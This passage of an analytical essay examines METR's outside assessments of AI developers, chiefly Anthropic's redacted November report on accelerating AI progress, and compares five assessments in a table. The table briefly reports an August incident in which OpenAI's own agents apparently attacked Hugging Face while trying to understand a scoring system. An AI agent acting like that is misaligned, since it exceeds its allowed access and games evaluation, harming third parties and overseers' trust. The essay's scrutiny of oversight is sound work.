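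METR's finding that the pace has doubled is compatible with Anthropic's statement that AI had sped things up by a factor of at least 1.5. But this doesn't resolve METR's complaint about the August report, because there METR was comparing a public statement with the company's private figures on the same subject.

### The dispute over redactions

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the November assessment, a much broader right than in its October agreement with METR. McCandlish describes the two projects as separate. METR was allowed to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether the assessment's findings depended on it.

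METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR published a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, and said that some of the redactions were hard even to describe without revealing secrets. It concedes that the public must rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal.

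Readers can follow and question METR's argument from benchmark scores, but its finding that nothing seemed likely to stop further progress over the next 12 months is much harder to assess, because Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR says its own view of these bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information, and someone who could read the analysis might give it reason to change that view again.

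McCandlish defended the redactions on the day the assessment came out. He leads much of Anthropic's safety work and is its responsible scaling officer, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls, Outside Research Group Says* (2026), he wrote that METR had reached its conclusions completely independently and that many of them matched his own. He called the missing details commercially sensitive and argued that "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster" would worsen the dangers METR was worried about. He described this as a trade-off and said he believed the company had made the right call, though it was still weighing the pros and cons.

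His argument is stronger here than it would be on most subjects. A detailed account of why one company's research has sped up could help every other company speed up too, whereas a published finding that an assistant makes users lonely doesn't help anyone else make users lonely. But a company interested only in its market share would redact the same pages. Anthropic told METR that it was removing information "that could accelerate other AI developers", and it would have good reason to do so whether it feared faster progress or stronger competitors.

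McCandlish's reasoning also applies better to the causes of the acceleration than to its size. Yet the Associated Press reports that the redactions limited METR's ability to give more detailed estimates of how much progress had accelerated. The reason may be innocent, since an estimate for each stage of training would show competitors where the gains were coming from. METR was able to publish a single overall figure, which wouldn't reveal this.

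Another qualified reader with no stake in Anthropic could study the full 100 pages and tell the public which redactions protected dangerous information, without revealing what was under them. That reader could also check METR's work. thezvi, who would have liked fewer redactions but thinks the report was worthwhile despite them, suggests that Congress subpoena it. Another route might be Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which could have requested an outside review of the August risk report but had not, as thezvi points out in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

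McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis "in the coming weeks", including where the company stands under its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it will adopt as its models become more capable. The most useful part would be a plain statement of whether Anthropic thinks it has crossed the early warning threshold and, if so, when. Anthropic could disclose both without revealing how it trains its models.

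### New questions, different answers and known answers

The table compares the five assessments with the clearest accounts. METR carried out all of them, with help from others in assessing the Hugging Face attack.

| Assessment | Who chose the question? | Access | What the company had said | What METR concluded | Redactions and other limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February risk report, automated R&D (May 2026) | Anthropic, by writing the report | The report, and some non-public evidence from other work | The risk was acceptably small | The report didn't adequately support its conclusion | METR didn't judge whether Anthropic was right to leave evidence out |
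| Frontier Risk Report (May 2026) | METR, with the agreement of four companies | Internal models, their written reasoning and non-public evidence | Varied by company | Six findings on agents' means, motives and opportunities | Companies approved disclosures, and little that mattered was missing |
| Hugging Face attack (August 2026) | METR and OpenAI, after the attack | Records and staff, over six days on site | Its own agents were probably responsible | The agents mainly wanted to understand the scoring | One incident, and little time |
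| Anthropic's rate of progress (November 2026) | Anthropic proposed the subject, and METR investigated three questions | Internal data and about 15 interviews over 11 weeks | AI made research faster, but by less than two | Models were improving about twice as fast as before | Anthropic removed most of the key evidence |
| August risk report, automated R&D (November 2026) | Anthropic, by writing the report | Public and private versions, and internal data | The risk was low | The risk was low, but the models may have crossed the warning threshold | METR described the redactions that mattered |

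Only some of this work raised new questions. The clearest example is METR's comparison of agents at four companies. Its objection in May may be another. METR told Anthropic to consider substantial acceleration at an earlier stage, and by August the company was publishing a statement about that, though it may have been planning to do so anyway.

METR more often gave a different answer to a question the company had already asked. It found Anthropic's February argument too weak, and thought the company's July models might already have crossed the early warning threshold. On the rate of progress, METR's answer wasn't very different from Anthropic's. Anthropic had its own index, its own surveys and a private estimate just under two. thezvi adds that Anthropic had already published a figure of about 1.7 for the growth in benchmark scores, in the system card for a Haiku model. METR's main achievement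 was to publish a higher and more candid figure under an independent organisation's name.

Anthropic's employees had asked how fast their company was accelerating, and measured it with some care, before METR arrived. This counts against the strong form of the argument for a separate safety body. Readers still lacked a frank answer, and to get one they would have needed someone with the right to publish it.

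However, it is unclear how unwelcome the answer was. It was awkward for Anthropic, whose chief executive had called for slower progress two months earlier. But the assessment came out two weeks before the company sold shares to the public, and some investors may have been pleased that its models were improving twice as fast. McCandlish agreed with many of the conclusions. Anthropic's willingness to let outsiders publish this finding is weak evidence that it would let them publish one that could only hurt sales.

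These five assessments all concern AI agents, misaligned models or the automation of research, which are the subjects METR was set up to study. None examines whether people become dependent on Claude or ChatGPT, or whether launch schedules leave enough time for testing. METR reasonably works on what it knows best, but it does so much of the outside work that its interests help decide which questions go unasked. An economist or a psychologist with the same 11 weeks inside Anthropic would probably have asked for different data.

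Published assessments also can't show what METR wanted to study but couldn't. OpenAI's footnote about the broader survey METR proposed is a rare glimpse of such a negotiation. If assessors listed every subject they asked to examine and the company's answer, readers could see whether companies were more willing to let assessors examine some subjects than others.
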